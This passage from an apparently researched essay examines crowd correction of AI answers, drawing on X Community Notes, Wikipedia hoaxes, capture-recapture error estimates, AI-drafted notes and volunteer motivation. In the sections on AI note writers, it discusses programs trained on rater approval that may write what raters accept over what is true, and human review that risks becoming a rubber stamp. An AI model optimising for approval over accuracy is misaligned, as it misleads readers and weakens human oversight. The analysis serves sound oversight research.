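This is above the threshold of 0.4, so X would show the note. If the smaller club wrote the opposite note and everyone voted the other way, that note would score (6 × 0.8 − 24 × 0.2)/42 = 0. The larger club wins because it has more members, and their political variety makes its approval look like broad agreement.

A developer could try to learn a separate scale for each subject, but both clubs would have to judge many of the same claims. This approach would still fail where one faction has driven out the other. After the Croatian administrators blocked their critics, most of the remaining voters might well have agreed with each other, so an algorithm that detects disagreement would have found little.

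National history poses a further difficulty because the left and right in one country may share a flattering belief about its past, in which case their agreement would be weak evidence that the belief is true. People from a neighbouring country might not share it, though they may have myths of their own. The developer could also ask its model the same question in several languages and send any conflicting answers to people from each country.

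### Telling experts from an organised group

Experts and organised groups can look alike because both are small, confident and often at odds with the majority. Agreement within a group doesn't prove collusion, since people who know the answer will also agree.

The pattern of a judge's wrong answers is better evidence of partisanship than the judge's overall accuracy. Suppose a developer tests each judge on 40 statements about a contested subject, of which 20 have true answers that favour the judge's side and 20 have true answers that go against it. An honest expert might get two wrong in each half. A partisan might get none wrong in the first half and four in the second. Both score 90%, so a rule that weights votes by overall accuracy would treat them equally. One lopsided result proves little, because someone who makes four random mistakes has about a 5% chance of making all four in the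 second half. But if most members of a club show the same pattern, chance is unlikely to be the reason.

The test needs answers that neither side controls, which may be scarce. It also cannot distinguish deliberate distortion from a sincere shared mistake. But the motive hardly matters when combining votes, and a developer should give people who make the same mistakes roughly one vote between them.

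Limiting a group's votes would also weaken real experts, who may all belong to the only club for their subject. They need a way to win an argument with evidence instead of votes, such as a page from a factory manual or an archive record. Someone who doesn't know the subject can often check that the document is real and supports the correction. This is harder when the dispute is about how to interpret the records, as in much of the argument over Polish history. In such cases, the developer may do better to have the model describe the disagreement and what each side relies on.

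## Which errors nobody checks

Even accurate, independent judges can correct only the errors they see. Coverage is the share of all errors that receive an accurate correction that readers can see. An error can stay uncorrected because nobody writes a correction, readers never see the correction, or it appears after most readers have gone.

### No note, a hidden note or a late one

X users can request a note on a post they doubt. In *Request a Note*, Chuai, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that users had requested notes on 2.4 million posts between July 2024 and May 2025. Only 6.3% of the posts received the five requests needed to alert the system's top writers. The researchers retrieved 98,685 English posts that had passed this threshold, and 46.4% of them had no note of any kind. Some of these posts may have contained no errors, since people also request notes on posts they merely dislike.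 But when GPT-4.1 rated how misleading the posts were from 0 to 1, those without notes scored almost as high on average (0.39) as those with notes (0.41). AI programs now write notes too, and Miller and colleagues report that most of the AI-written notes X displays are on posts for which no human had proposed one.

Readers never see most of the notes that volunteers do write. In 2025 the Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas analysed 1.76 million notes from January 2021 to March 2025 and found that X had left more than 90% of them unpublished. The share of posts that display a note is slightly higher, because a post counts if any one of its notes is published. Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues (2025), in *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X*, examined about a million posts with at least one proposed note and found that 13.55% ever displayed one.

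Neither figure measures coverage, because both leave out false posts that nobody wrote a note on and include notes that don't correct anything. In about 105,000 of the English notes, people commented on the notes system itself, often to argue that a post needed no note. The post with the most notes was Donald Trump's police mugshot with a caption about election interference. It received 90 notes, and X displayed none of them.

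Mohammadi and colleagues found that 87.7% of all notes had the status "needs more ratings", while about 4% had been judged unhelpful. DDIA reported that 17% of English notes had no ratings in early 2025, up from 8% in 2024, although the newer notes had less time to collect them. According to Indicator, a publication about digital deception, the share of new volunteers who write a second note within four months has fallen from 67% to 54%.

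Notes that do appear are often late. In a study of about 30,000 notes on health posts, *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) found a median of 10.4 hours before someone wrote the first note and another 7.2 hours before a note received a verdict. Across all subjects, de la Fuente and colleagues found a median delay of more than 15 hours between a misleading post and a visible note. DDIA gives an average of 14 days for 2025, but it measured the time until publication became definite, so the figure probably reflects the two-week lock on a note's status. Even the shorter delays matter, because a typical post has reached about 80% of its audience after 15 hours, according to research that Mohammadi and colleagues cite.

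Many people now ask a chatbot before any note appears. *Fact-check?* (2026) looked at posts where users had questioned Grok, the chatbot built into X. Of the 968 posts that eventually displayed a note, only 5.7% had one before anyone questioned Grok, and the median note appeared 7.3 hours after the first question. People who asked early therefore had no displayed note to compare with Grok's answer.

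A slow correction should do less harm when a chatbot gets a lasting fact wrong than when an X post does. An X post gets little attention after a day or two, but people may ask a chatbot about the same river for years, so a correction that takes a month can still help most of them. It won't help those who have already read the wrong answer unless the developer messages them.

### What fact-checkers' samples measure

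To measure coverage directly, a researcher needs a list of false posts chosen without regard to whether they had notes. Professional fact-checkers have such lists. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, identified false posts about the 2026 US midterm elections, and 93.1% of them had no note, according to The Straits Times' *X Community Notes 'failed' to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026). The other 13 had one, which implies a sample of about 188 posts. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, made a similar check of posts about US elections in 2024 (Fortune, 2024). Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, used posts that the news agency AFP's US bureau had debunked since April 2025.

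| Sample of false posts | Platform | Share with a visible note |
|---|---|---|
| 283 posts about US elections, 2024 | X | 26% |
| About 188 posts about the midterms, 2026 | X | 6.9% |
| Posts debunked by AFP's US bureau | X | 20.5% |
| Posts debunked by AFP's US bureau | Instagram | 3.0% |

The table doesn't show that X got worse between 2024 and 2026, because different people chose the posts in different ways. The midterm sample may also be less varied than it looks. NewsGuard's election tracker recorded 382 appearances of only 27 false claims across 12 platforms, according to EconoTimes' *X Accounted for 55% of Tracked Midterm False-Claim Appearances, NewsGuard Says* (2026). If the 188 posts came from that tracker, a few popular claims that volunteers didn't correct could account for much of the 93.1%.

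Volunteers who correct few of the items on a fact-checker's list may be correcting other things. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta’s election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren’t always fact checks*, collected 6,519 notes that Meta displayed in the month before the midterms. Only about a quarter concerned US politics, and many offered opinions or unnecessary context instead of checking a fact. Meta told Mantzarlis that it now labels twice as many posts a day through notes as it did through its American fact-checking partners. That is compatible with the 3% figure. If volunteers corrected 20% of 900 false posts about scams and faked pictures, and 3% of 100 about politics, they would have corrected 183 of the 1,000 posts, or 18%, but a fact-checker who looked only at politics would report 3%.

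The deletion of corrected posts can also make coverage look too low, but other biases make it look too high. Once a fact-checker has debunked a claim, volunteers have an article to cite, and X publishes 12.7% of notes that cite a certified fact-checking organisation, compared with 8.1% of other notes (Stewart, Greenwold and Marselo, 2025, *Community Notes*). More importantly, a fact-checker's list contains only errors that somebody has already found. This is a serious limitation for niche subjects, because no agency keeps a list of false statements about the Moskvitch 402, for example.

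### Differences between languages

Stewart and colleagues sorted 671,358 notes from September 2024 to June 2025 by language. English accounted for 62% of them, and the five most common languages for over 90%. Only 391 notes were in Hindi, and fewer than 700 were in all the Indian languages combined, although India is among the ten countries that post most on X. Some Indian volunteers presumably write in English, and the system had only reached India in April 2024. But a late start doesn't explain every gap. Germany and Italy joined in the same month and post at similar rates, yet there were nearly five times as many notes in German as in Italian.

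The share of notes that X publishes also varies, from 5.8% in Polish to 24.3% in Serbian among languages with more than 1,000 notes. X uses different scoring models for newer regions and smaller languages, partly to help notes pass with fewer raters, so a high rate doesn't prove that the notes are better. Of the 48 languages with fewer than 100 notes, 42 had none published. Much of this is due to the small number of notes. If X published 8% of notes in every language, a language with five notes would still have none published about two-thirds of the time.

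Writing more notes does not guarantee more visible corrections. According to DDIA, the share of English notes that were published fell from 9.5% in 2023 to 4.9% in early 2025 as volunteers wrote notes faster than others could rate them. Over the same period, the Spanish share rose from 3.6% to 7.1%.

Volunteers rarely carry corrections from one language to another. Mohammadi and colleagues found that only 16% of note writers had written in more than one language. An AI developer could do better, since a fact such as an engine size is the same in every language, and a Russian speaker's correction could also fix the Hindi answer. But the developer would still need reviewers who can read local records. An article in Tech Policy Press about South Asia recommends that platforms recruit reviewers in smaller languages all year round and adjust their publication thresholds for each language. Recruiting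 is safer than lowering thresholds, because a lower threshold lets a handful of people, possibly with an agenda, decide what everyone sees.

### One reader or a million

AI answers are harder to cover than social media posts because a chatbot writes a new answer for each user, and often nobody else reads it. Posts that attract notes are often very popular. Those in *COMMUNITYNOTES* (2025), a dataset of posts and their notes, averaged about 20,000 likes. Everyone who sees such a post sees the same text, so one knowledgeable reader can alert all the others.

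If a share q of viewers know the subject and n people see the answer, the chance that at least one of them knows the subject is

1 − (1 − q)^n

This assumes that each viewer is an independent draw from the same population. The table shows the results for three values of q.

| Share of viewers who know the subject | 1 viewer | 100 viewers | 10,000 viewers | 1 million viewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
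| 1 in 10 million | 0.00001% | 0.001% | 0.1% | 9.5% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.001% | 0.1% | 9.5% | Over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 9.5% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

A popular post with a mistake about an obscure river will almost certainly reach someone who knows the river, while a private answer with the same mistake almost certainly won't. But that person may not notice the mistake or report it. With the invented probabilities used earlier, 60% of knowledgeable viewers notice an error and 10% of those report it, so only 6% of knowledgeable viewers report it. If 1 in 100,000 viewers is knowledgeable (q = 1/100,000), a post with a million viewers has only a 45% chance of getting at least one report.

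The right value of q depends on who asks. Questions about which carburettor fits a Moskvitch 402 probably come mostly from owners, so q might be one in ten instead of one in 100,000. But an owner who needs to ask about the carburettor can't easily judge that part of the answer, though they may well notice a wrong engine size mentioned in passing. Private conversations are therefore more likely to expose errors in the background details of an answer than in the part the user asked for.

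AI search summaries fall somewhere in between, because many people may type the same search and read similar text. Grok's public replies on X can also have a large audience.

### Grouping the same claim across conversations

A developer can enlarge the audience by treating similar answers as one. X already does this with pictures and videos. Volunteers can write a note about an image, and X shows the note on every post that contains the same image. This is useful because 65% of the requested posts that Chuai and colleagues studied contained media. De la Fuente and colleagues describe a similar feature for links.

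Text from a chatbot is harder to match because the wording changes each time. The developer would have to break answers into separate claims, identify what each claim is about, and group those that mean the same thing. At q = 1/100,000, the chance that at least one reader knew better would rise from 0.001% for a single conversation to 9.5% if 10,000 conversations said that the Neuse lies west of Goldsboro. A single accepted correction could then apply to the whole group. Grouping answers by question would also show when the model gives different users different answers, which would mean that at least some of those answers are wrong. Reviewers would need to see only the claim, so the rest of the conversation could stay private.

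If conversations about different things are grouped by mistake, a correction could spread to statements that were right. For example, two cars may share a name, and two versions of the same car may have different engines. The more conversations a correction affects, the more carefully someone should check that they all concern the same thing.

Grouping claims by the kind of mistake they contain may also help. Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Better with Experience*, classified 4,874 helpful notes on health posts and found that the same problems recurred, such as presenting a correlation as a cause. One helpful note corrected a claim using the context of a quotation, but the writers of later notes on similar claims didn't check the context, and raters judged those notes unhelpful. Reviewers can use a list of recurring mistakes to decide what to look for, but someone still has to check each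 fact.

Grouping barely helps with the rarest claims. If three people a year ask about a minor tributary of the River Yare, grouping their conversations still gives only three readers. Claims like that need structured annotation instead.

### Errors that lasted for years

The Scots-language Wikipedia shows that errors can survive in public when few qualified people read them. In August 2020, a Reddit user pointed out that an American teenager who didn't speak Scots had written more than 20,000 of its articles, about a third of the site. The teenager had started at 12 and become an administrator. Many of the articles were English sentences with altered spellings and words from an online dictionary, which a fluent speaker could recognise almost at once. About 1.5 million people in Scotland had said in the 2011 census that they could speak Scots, but nearly all of them also read English and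 had little reason to use the much smaller Scots edition.

In the other case, an editor called Zhemao spent years inventing medieval Russian history on the Chinese Wikipedia. The hoax covered more than 200 connected articles, including one about a huge silver mine at Kashin that never existed. Zhemao claimed to have a degree in Russian history and supported the articles with detailed references, many of them to Russian books. In 2022 the Chinese novelist Yifan became interested in the mine and asked Russian speakers to look up the sources, but they couldn't find the cited passages. Zhemao later admitted to relying on translation software and making up what was missing.

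People who knew Scots could easily have recognised the Scots errors, but they weren't looking at the pages. The Zhemao articles had interested readers, but exposing the articles required someone who knew Russian and doubted a page that appeared well sourced. AI answers on niche subjects can have both problems. The Wikipedia pages were also permanent, so anyone could examine them later, whereas nobody but the user may ever see a private chatbot answer.

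A lack of complaints is weak evidence that an answer is right when users rarely report errors. Suppose 5% of a model's statements are false, and users never complain about true ones. If users report 90% of the false statements, only about 0.5% of the statements without complaints are false. If they report only 0.1% of them, the figure is still almost exactly 5%.

### Estimating the errors nobody has found

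Two groups of checkers can help a developer estimate how many errors remain by checking the same AI answers without consulting each other. This method, capture–recapture, comes from ecology, where researchers mark some animals, release them, and see how many marked ones turn up in a second catch.

Say the first group finds 40 errors and the second finds 30, with 12 in common. The second group has found 12 of the first group's 40, or 30%. If it found 30% of all the errors, then its own 30 must be 30% of the total, which makes the total 100:

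total errors ≈ 40 × 30/12 = 100

Together the groups have found 40 + 30 − 12 = 58 different errors, so about 42 remain unfound. This estimate is rough because the overlap is so small, and a standard formula gives a 95% range of about 65 to 130 errors in total.

The calculation assumes that the second group is no more likely to find an error if the first group found it. In practice, some errors are easier to spot, and both groups tend to find those. If there are 100 easy errors and 100 hard ones, and each group finds 60% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones, each finds 70 errors. On average they share 36 easy errors and one hard one, so the estimated total is 70 × 70/37 = 132. Together the groups have found 103 errors, so the developer would conclude that about 29 remain, when the true number is 97.

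In the extreme case, both groups have the same blind spot. If both trust a handbook that gives the wrong production date, neither will report an answer that repeats that date. Such errors don't affect the overlap, so the estimate stays at 100 whether there are ten of them or a thousand.

Other departures from the assumption push the estimate up. Two groups that know different areas, such as engines and bodywork, will share few errors even if each has found nearly everything in its own area. Meta's volunteers and AFP, for example, have a low overlap, but they concentrate on different subjects. The 3% figure would be a fair estimate of the volunteers' coverage of all false Instagram posts only if the two chose posts independently. Mistaken reports also inflate the total, because two groups seldom make the same false complaint, so reports should be checked before the estimate is calculated.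 If 6 of the first group's 40 reports and 5 of the second's 30 were wrong, and none of those were among the 12 in common, the estimate would fall from 100 to 34 × 25/12 = 71.

As with individual judges, it helps if the two groups rely on different evidence, such as mechanics who have worked on the car and researchers who use factory records. The developer can also test for shared blind spots by telling both groups that some answers contain deliberate mistakes, then planting errors, including some copied from the hobby's standard reference books. If the groups find most of the other planted errors but miss the copied ones, the total number of errors is probably higher than the estimate based on their overlap.

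## Having AI draft corrections and people judge them

An AI program can read far more posts than any group of volunteers, so it can draft corrections that nobody would otherwise write. Since September 2025, X has let such programs propose Community Notes, which people still rate. X announced the plan that July with the words "AI helping humans. Humans still in charge", according to The Week's *A new era for fact checking on social media* (2025). An AI developer could divide the work on its model's answers the same way, with a program drafting corrections and enthusiasts deciding which are right.

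### How AI writers earn the right to propose notes

Anyone can run an AI writer through the AI Note Writer API, which supplies posts to the program and accepts its notes. The program can write only about posts that X supplies, which are those that users have requested a note on or questioned in some other way, such as by asking Grok whether they are true. In June 2026 the smallest of the four feeds of these posts contained about 430 posts a day and the largest about 24,000, according to Miller and colleagues. New writers start with the smallest feed.

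X first checks a new writer's 50 most recent notes, which volunteers have not yet rated. At least 95% must have working links, and at least 98% must pass an abuse filter. A model called ClaimOpinion, which X trained on past ratings, must also predict that enough of the notes address the post's claim without adding opinion. None of these checks directly tests whether a note is true. Of the 65 accounts that began the process, 32 published notes for rating, and 19 of those are still active.

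After that, the number of notes a writer may submit depends on its success rate:

success rate = (notes shown − notes judged unhelpful)/notes submitted

| Success rate | Notes allowed per day |
|---|---|
| 5% | 15 |
| 10% | 50 |
| 15% | 200 |
| 20% or more | 500 |

A writer that doubles its success rate from 10% to 20% can submit ten times as many notes, so writers have an incentive to avoid notes that might fail. X uses a writer's success rate over its last 100 notes or over the last 14 days, whichever is higher. The 14-day rate leaves out undecided notes with fewer than 10 ratings, so writers aren't penalized for covering posts that few people see.

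### How X's own writer works

The busiest AI writer is the Community Writer, which X runs itself. Miller and colleagues, who work for the platform, describe its steps and report how many posts from the largest feed got through each one between 2 and 29 June 2026:

1. **Selecting posts.** A model predicts which posts will end up with a visible note, using the text, the author's history, and counts of views, likes and replies. It kept 116,649 of 682,889 posts.
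2. **Drafting.** Two versions of Grok search the web and X, and each writes up to three notes. One version has had extra training on notes that raters found helpful. Either can decline if the post isn't misleading or if it can't find good enough sources. They produced drafts for 76,787 posts.
3. **Filtering.** One filter predicts how people will rate the draft. Another compares it with the writer's 100 latest successful notes and 100 latest failures. A third checks whether the sources match any pictures or video in the post. Drafts for 8,981 posts survived.
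4. **Deleting weak notes.** The program checks the ratings every minute and deletes notes that seem likely to fail, sometimes after only three ratings. It may also submit a revised note after one or three hours. In the end, 946 posts displayed one of its notes.

Across all feeds, the Community Writer produced 41% of the notes proposed in June and 52% of the notes shown, but used only 22% of the ratings. Per rating, it got almost four times as many notes shown as all other writers combined. Part of this advantage comes from deleting weak notes before they collect more ratings, which saves volunteers' time but doesn't improve the remaining notes.

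Among posts with a visible note, 42% had no note proposed by a person and 30% had none proposed by AI. Miller and colleagues conclude that AI writers mostly add to what people do. The 42% probably overstates how much they add, because a volunteer who sees a good AI note has little reason to write another. The Community Writer was first on 60% of the posts where both it and someone else proposed notes.

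The number of notes visible on X each day rose 86% between September 2025 and September 2026. The Community Writer's accounts wrote 55% of the notes shown in September 2026, according to DiResta (2026) in *Briefing*. All other writers together therefore produced about 16% fewer visible notes than X showed a year earlier (0.45 × 1.86 ≈ 0.84). This suggests that the AI notes added much more than they replaced, although some volunteers may have left for other reasons.

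### Who controls the AI writers

AI-written notes went from a small share of visible notes to a majority in less than a year. In November 2025, the Columbia Journalism Review article *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* put the share at 5–10%. Indicator found that eight AI accounts wrote 50.3% of visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026, and described their operators as a tiny group of hobbyists and researchers. It later emerged that X itself ran the accounts that wrote most of the published AI notes. In September, six accounts powered by the Community Writer wrote more than 90% of all AI notes.

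The Community Writer uses the same public interface and has the same quota as its competitors. But DiResta points out that outsiders must pay for Grok and for access to posts on X, which often contain the best evidence. X can also afford far more attempts. In June, the Community Writer produced about 240,000 drafts to get about 3,600 visible notes. About 9% of the notes it submitted, including those it deleted, became visible, which is no better than the rate for other leading AI writers.

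### How AI notes compare with human ones

According to R Street, X showed 18.0% of AI-written notes and 8.9% of human-written ones between September 2025 and March 2026. The AI writers may have had better targets, because they chose from posts that users had already questioned, while people could write about any post.

In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) compared 1,614 AI-written notes with 1,332 human-written notes on the same posts, using 108,169 ratings. The two MIT researchers, who have also published with X staff, built the AI writer themselves and ran it for three months from November 2025. It used Grok to gather evidence and GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, to write the notes.

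X showed 13% of the AI notes and 18% of the human ones, the opposite of R Street's result. But the AI writer had to wait until enough users had flagged a post, so its notes usually appeared later and received a median of 22 ratings, compared with 51 for human notes. To make the comparison fairer, Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post. AI notes then averaged 0.21 and human notes 0.18, on a scale where a note normally needs 0.4 to be shown. The difference was small but statistically significant.

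The AI notes' advantage seems to come mainly from sources and tone. On average, 58% of favourable ratings of AI notes praised their sources, compared with 51% for human notes, and critics called the AI notes biased less often. But critics labelled both kinds of note "incorrect" about equally often (24% and 23%). They more often said that an AI note wasn't needed (37% against 26%), often because the program had taken a joke or an opinion literally.

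None of these comparisons had independent experts check whether the notes were true. They show that people accept AI notes at least as readily as human ones, which is weaker evidence of accuracy than the checks researchers have done on human notes about vaccines.

### Letting people correct the AI's draft

X introduced Collaborative Notes in February 2026. An experienced volunteer flags a post, Grok drafts a note, and other volunteers rate it and suggest changes that Grok may use in a revision. This is close to what an AI developer would need, because an angler could say that the river is the Little River and leave the searching and writing to the program.

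In *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026) analysed 19,146 versions of such notes on 10,600 posts. About 40% of people's suggestions disputed a claim, and another 21% were about whether the post needed a note. Grok adopted 38% of suggestions that criticised a source but only 1% of those that expressed a moral or personal judgment. Later versions generally scored higher, although many notes got worse before they got better. Revisions that incorporated a challenge to the main claim raised the score by about 0.09 more than other revisions.

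Despite this, X showed only 1.8% of collaborative notes, compared with 14.1% of other AI notes and 9.0% of human ones over the same period. The main problem seems to be a lack of raters. The median collaborative note had only five raters across all its versions, half of what a note generally needs. Only 41% of people who rated the first version came back to rate the second. De and colleagues suggest carrying some earlier ratings forward and reminding people to return. That would be especially useful on niche subjects, where a new version may not attract new raters.

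About 77% of the posts that received collaborative notes had no other proposed note, perhaps because these posts were harder to check or attracted less interest.

### Why rare subjects are harder for AI writers

An AI writer needs evidence it can find and link to. X's developer guide requires every note submitted through the API to include a web address as a source. Notes about a hobby with plenty of press coverage can meet this requirement. For example, *AI Note Writer*, a public log of an experimental program, includes a draft about how the black-and-white version of the series *Spider-Noir* was made, with links to two entertainment sites. But an owner's paper manual for a Moskvitch 402 has no web address unless somebody scans it and puts it online.

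Evidence on a related topic may not be enough to correct a post. Mahadevan's *Watching a bot attempt to fact-check* logs another AI writer's reasons for declining posts, and a common one is that it found a fact-check on a similar topic but not on the exact claim. Li and Bakker's program declined 6.9% of posts for lack of evidence. Many people had questioned those posts, so the share would probably be higher for obscure subjects. Declining is the right choice in these cases, but it leaves the error for a person to correct.

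AI programs can't read some online sources. DiResta, who built an AI to write responses to election rumours, reports in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (2026) that state and local government sites often block automated visitors. The program can then use the information only after a journalist or fact-checker publishes it elsewhere. Nobody is likely to republish material from a parish archive or a car club's members-only forum.

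Another gap is posts with few viewers, many of which the Community Writer's selection model skips because they are unlikely to collect enough ratings. This saves volunteers' time, but some of the skipped posts deserve a note. The largest feed contained 73.4% of the posts on which people wrote a successful note, and only 55.8% remained after selection, so the model discarded about a quarter of those in the feed. A similar rule for chatbot answers would discard nearly all answers about rare subjects, since each usually has one reader.

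Even when sources and viewers are plentiful, a program trained on ratings learns what raters accept, which may differ from what is true. The Community Writer uses past ratings to choose posts, write notes, filter drafts and delete failures. In the earlier example of 100 people judging a little-known fact, only 47.5 were right on average. A program trained to win their approval would do better by writing the wrong note. If it also deleted a note whenever the first three raters rejected it, it would delete a correct note on that subject 0.525³ = 14% of the time.

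The collaborative notes hint that better evidence does not always earn a note a higher rating. Grok was more likely to adopt suggestions that people could verify, but De and colleagues found no clear sign that these suggestions raised a note's score more than others did.

### Sending people the claims AI is unsure about

People don't have to judge every AI draft. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) explains that human–AI teams work best when the humans and the AI have complementary strengths, and describes combining their separate judgments as one way to use those strengths. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues tested this idea at Google DeepMind on 1,918 sentences from Gemini models' answers.

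Their AI checker split each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations and gave a verdict. It did this 50 times, and its confidence was the share of valid attempts that agreed. Its verdicts were 87.7% accurate, compared with 80.6% for the majority verdicts of people hired online. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Using the human verdicts for those sentences, which made up 14.6% of the total, raised overall accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3%.

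Showing people the AI's search results and selected quotations, but not its reasoning or verdict, raised the combined accuracy to 91.3%. When people also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict, they did better where the AI was right and worse where it was wrong. This fits Recchia and colleagues' finding that a model's answer sways the people checking it.

Practice may account for some of the gain from 89.3% to 91.3%, because many of the people who saw the quotations could have taken part before. In a later round, people working without AI help had improved so much that the combination reached 90.3%. The quotations no longer made a significant difference, and showing people the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate. Enthusiasts already know their subject, so AI help may affect them as it did these practised checkers.

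The method also misses many errors. The AI made about 236 mistakes, but only about 111 were among the 280 sentences sent to people. The other 125, more than half, were in sentences where the AI was fairly confident. Rare subjects may produce more of these confident mistakes, for instance when several websites have copied the same wrong engine size. A developer should also send enthusiasts a random sample of the claims its checker is confident about.

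### Final say or rubber stamp

X's arrangement can look like real human control because volunteers must approve each AI note before it becomes visible, and they reject or ignore most of them. CJR found AI notes that, during Donald Trump's second term, described him as a private citizen or as out of office, and the volunteers kept those notes from appearing.

Any rater knows who the president is, but on a niche subject most raters can only check whether the linked page supports the note. That check would still catch a mistake like the one in the Goldsboro answer, where the AI found the right page but misread it. It wouldn't reveal that the page itself was wrong, or that someone had a better source in their garage. Raters also choose only from the notes they receive, so whoever runs the AI writers largely decides which errors people consider. DiResta and co-authors argue that this has given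 X back much of the power that Community Notes was meant to give users.

The right reading depends on whether reviewers can tell correct drafts from wrong ones. A developer can measure this by including drafts it knows are wrong. Suppose 10% of drafts are wrong, and reviewers approve 90% of the correct ones and 80% of the wrong ones. About 9% of the approved corrections would then be wrong, so the review would have achieved almost nothing. If reviewers approved only 20% of the wrong drafts, about 2.4% of the approved corrections would be wrong.

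Starting with an enthusiast who knows the subject would probably work better for long-tail claims. That person marks the error and supplies the right answer or a photograph of the manual. The AI then looks for further evidence and writes the correction. A second enthusiast, who hasn't seen the AI's verdict, decides whether to accept the correction.

The developer should keep drafts private until people have judged them. In October 2025, an AI writer proposed a note falsely stating that a new video of a large protest in Boston was from 2017. X never showed the note publicly, but screenshots of the draft spread, and Senator Ted Cruz repeated the false claim in a post that has since disappeared.

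## What makes volunteers contribute carefully and honestly

Enthusiasts can start and approve corrections only if they keep participating, and their verdicts are useful only if they check before answering. Unpaid volunteers won't necessarily do either.

### Why people correct others, and why they stop

Volunteers usually say they contribute for enjoyment or out of a sense of duty. Oded Nov surveyed 151 Wikipedia editors for "What Motivates Wikipedians?" (2007) and found that fun and a belief in free knowledge ranked highest. Of the two, only fun was associated with more hours of editing. A few of the most active Community Notes writers told Indicator that they mostly want to make the internet a slightly better place. Enthusiasts already enjoy their subject, but they may not enjoy checking an AI's statements about it.

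Many people who start writing Community Notes on X soon stop, and the share who continue has fallen. Of those who began in January 2024, 67% returned within four months, compared with 54% of those who began in February 2025. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (Arjmandi-Lari, Mantzarlis and Stafford, 2025), since updated with data to June 2026, found a similar decline over longer periods. About 40% of people who began in the second half of 2023 were still writing notes a year later, compared with 31% of those who began in the second half of 2024. New writers have so far replaced the ones who left, but X can no longer attract more by opening the program to new countries, because it is already open to all of them.

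One possible explanation is that people lose heart when X doesn't show their notes. To test it, Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues compared new writers whose first note scored just above the 0.4 threshold with those whose first note scored just below it. Near the threshold, luck largely decides which side a note lands on, so the two groups should otherwise be alike. Having a first note shown raised the chance of writing a second by 9.6 percentage points, from about 69%. However, the 95% confidence interval runs from −3.3 to +23.5 points, so the true effect could be large or nothing at all. (An earlier version of the study put it at 5%, which Indicator reported as evidence that publication matters.)

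An accident in May 2025 suggests that visibility matters somewhat to contributors. Notes disappeared from X for a short time, and the number of contributors fell to 57% of its usual level. Some of those who carried on may not have noticed that the notes were gone.

Losing a few volunteers can do a lot of damage. Since 2024, the top 1% of writers on X's Community Notes have written 36% of the notes rated helpful. A niche hobby has far fewer people who could replace those who leave. If a developer recruited 40 owners of old Soviet cars and they left at the same rate as recent Community Notes writers, about 12 would remain after a year.

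### Raters avoid the hard cases

Volunteers who stay may still avoid work that takes effort. Wack, Warren and Alam (2026), in *The Laziness of the Crowd*, studied 2,250 posts about vaccines on which someone had proposed a Community Note between January 2024 and June 2025. They showed the posts, without the notes, to 382 Americans. Two of these people rated each post on how believable its claim was and how hard the claim would be to fact-check.

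X showed a note on 9.3% of the posts that people rated easiest to check and 5.0% of those they rated hardest. The odds of a visible note fell 19% with each extra point on the five-point difficulty scale, after adjusting for the post's likes and reposts and the author's followers. The gap was wider for claims that were both hard to check and believable. About 1 in 22 of those posts had a visible note, compared with 1 in 9 of the easy ones.

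Volunteers wrote as many notes on hard posts as on easy ones, but fewer people rated the notes on hard posts. The best note on one of the hardest posts received about 25 fewer ratings than the best note on one of the easiest. The drop was mostly in favourable ratings, and raters were no more likely to call these notes incorrect. Wack and colleagues conclude that raters avoid the effort of checking.

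The evidence for that motive is indirect. The people who judged difficulty were not Community Notes raters, and two people who saw the same post barely agreed on how hard it was. Such noise usually makes a real effect look smaller, so the true penalty may be larger. Notes on hard posts also contained slightly fewer links, so some may have deserved less support. Based on GPT-4.1's checks using web search, the hard claims don't seem to have been true more often.

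A rater who skips a claim about vaccine trials because they don't understand it is doing the right thing, so "laziness" may also be the wrong word. But nobody better qualified takes the rater's place. Wack and colleagues suggest giving more credit for rating difficult notes and sending stalled notes to raters with a track record in the subject. The second suggestion is better for claims on niche subjects, because extra credit could tempt people to guess.

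### Thanks, badges and status

Small tokens of thanks can lead volunteers to contribute much more. In "Experimental Study of Informal Rewards in Peer Production", Restivo and van de Rijt (2012) randomly selected some of the most productive 1% of Wikipedia editors and gave them a "barnstar", a picture that editors award each other. Over the next three months, recipients edited about 60% more than similar editors who didn't get one. In a later experiment by the same researchers, awards increased output only among editors who were already very active.

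Symbolic awards can motivate newcomers too. In "Fostering Public Good Contributions with Symbolic Awards", Jana Gallus (2017) worked with the German-language Wikipedia to give awards to randomly chosen new editors. The awards raised the share still editing the next month by about 20%, and some of the effect lasted a year. They brought no money or career benefit, and most recipients used pseudonyms, so a developer could thank enthusiasts publicly without asking for their real names.

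The evidence for badges that reward reaching a target is weaker. On Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, Anderson, Huttenlocher and colleagues (2013) found a "steering" effect: people did more of whatever a badge rewarded as they approached the target, and less once they had the badge. But Hoernle, Kehne and colleagues (2020) argued in "The Phantom Steering Effect in Q&A Websites" that some of this surge is an illusion. People are more likely to reach a target on a day when they are very active, so activity seems to peak around the award even if the badge motivates nobody. They estimated that only about 20% of users respond to badges.

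These studies mostly measured how much people contributed, which is a poor guide to how careful they were. A badge for judging 500 statements would reward someone who clicks "true" 500 times. A safer system would reward accuracy on statements the developer has already checked, and let people skip as many as they like without losing credit.

Asking people about the subjects they know best also helps. In "Motivating Experts to Contribute to Digital Public Goods", Chen, Farzan and colleagues (2023) invited academic economists to comment on Wikipedia articles. Even with a plain invitation, 45% expressed interest. The economists wrote longer and better comments when the articles were closer to their own research, or when the researchers promised to acknowledge them publicly. These were professionals, but an Avantime owner may likewise be more willing to check ten statements about the Avantime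 than ten about French cars in general.

### When payment helps and when it backfires

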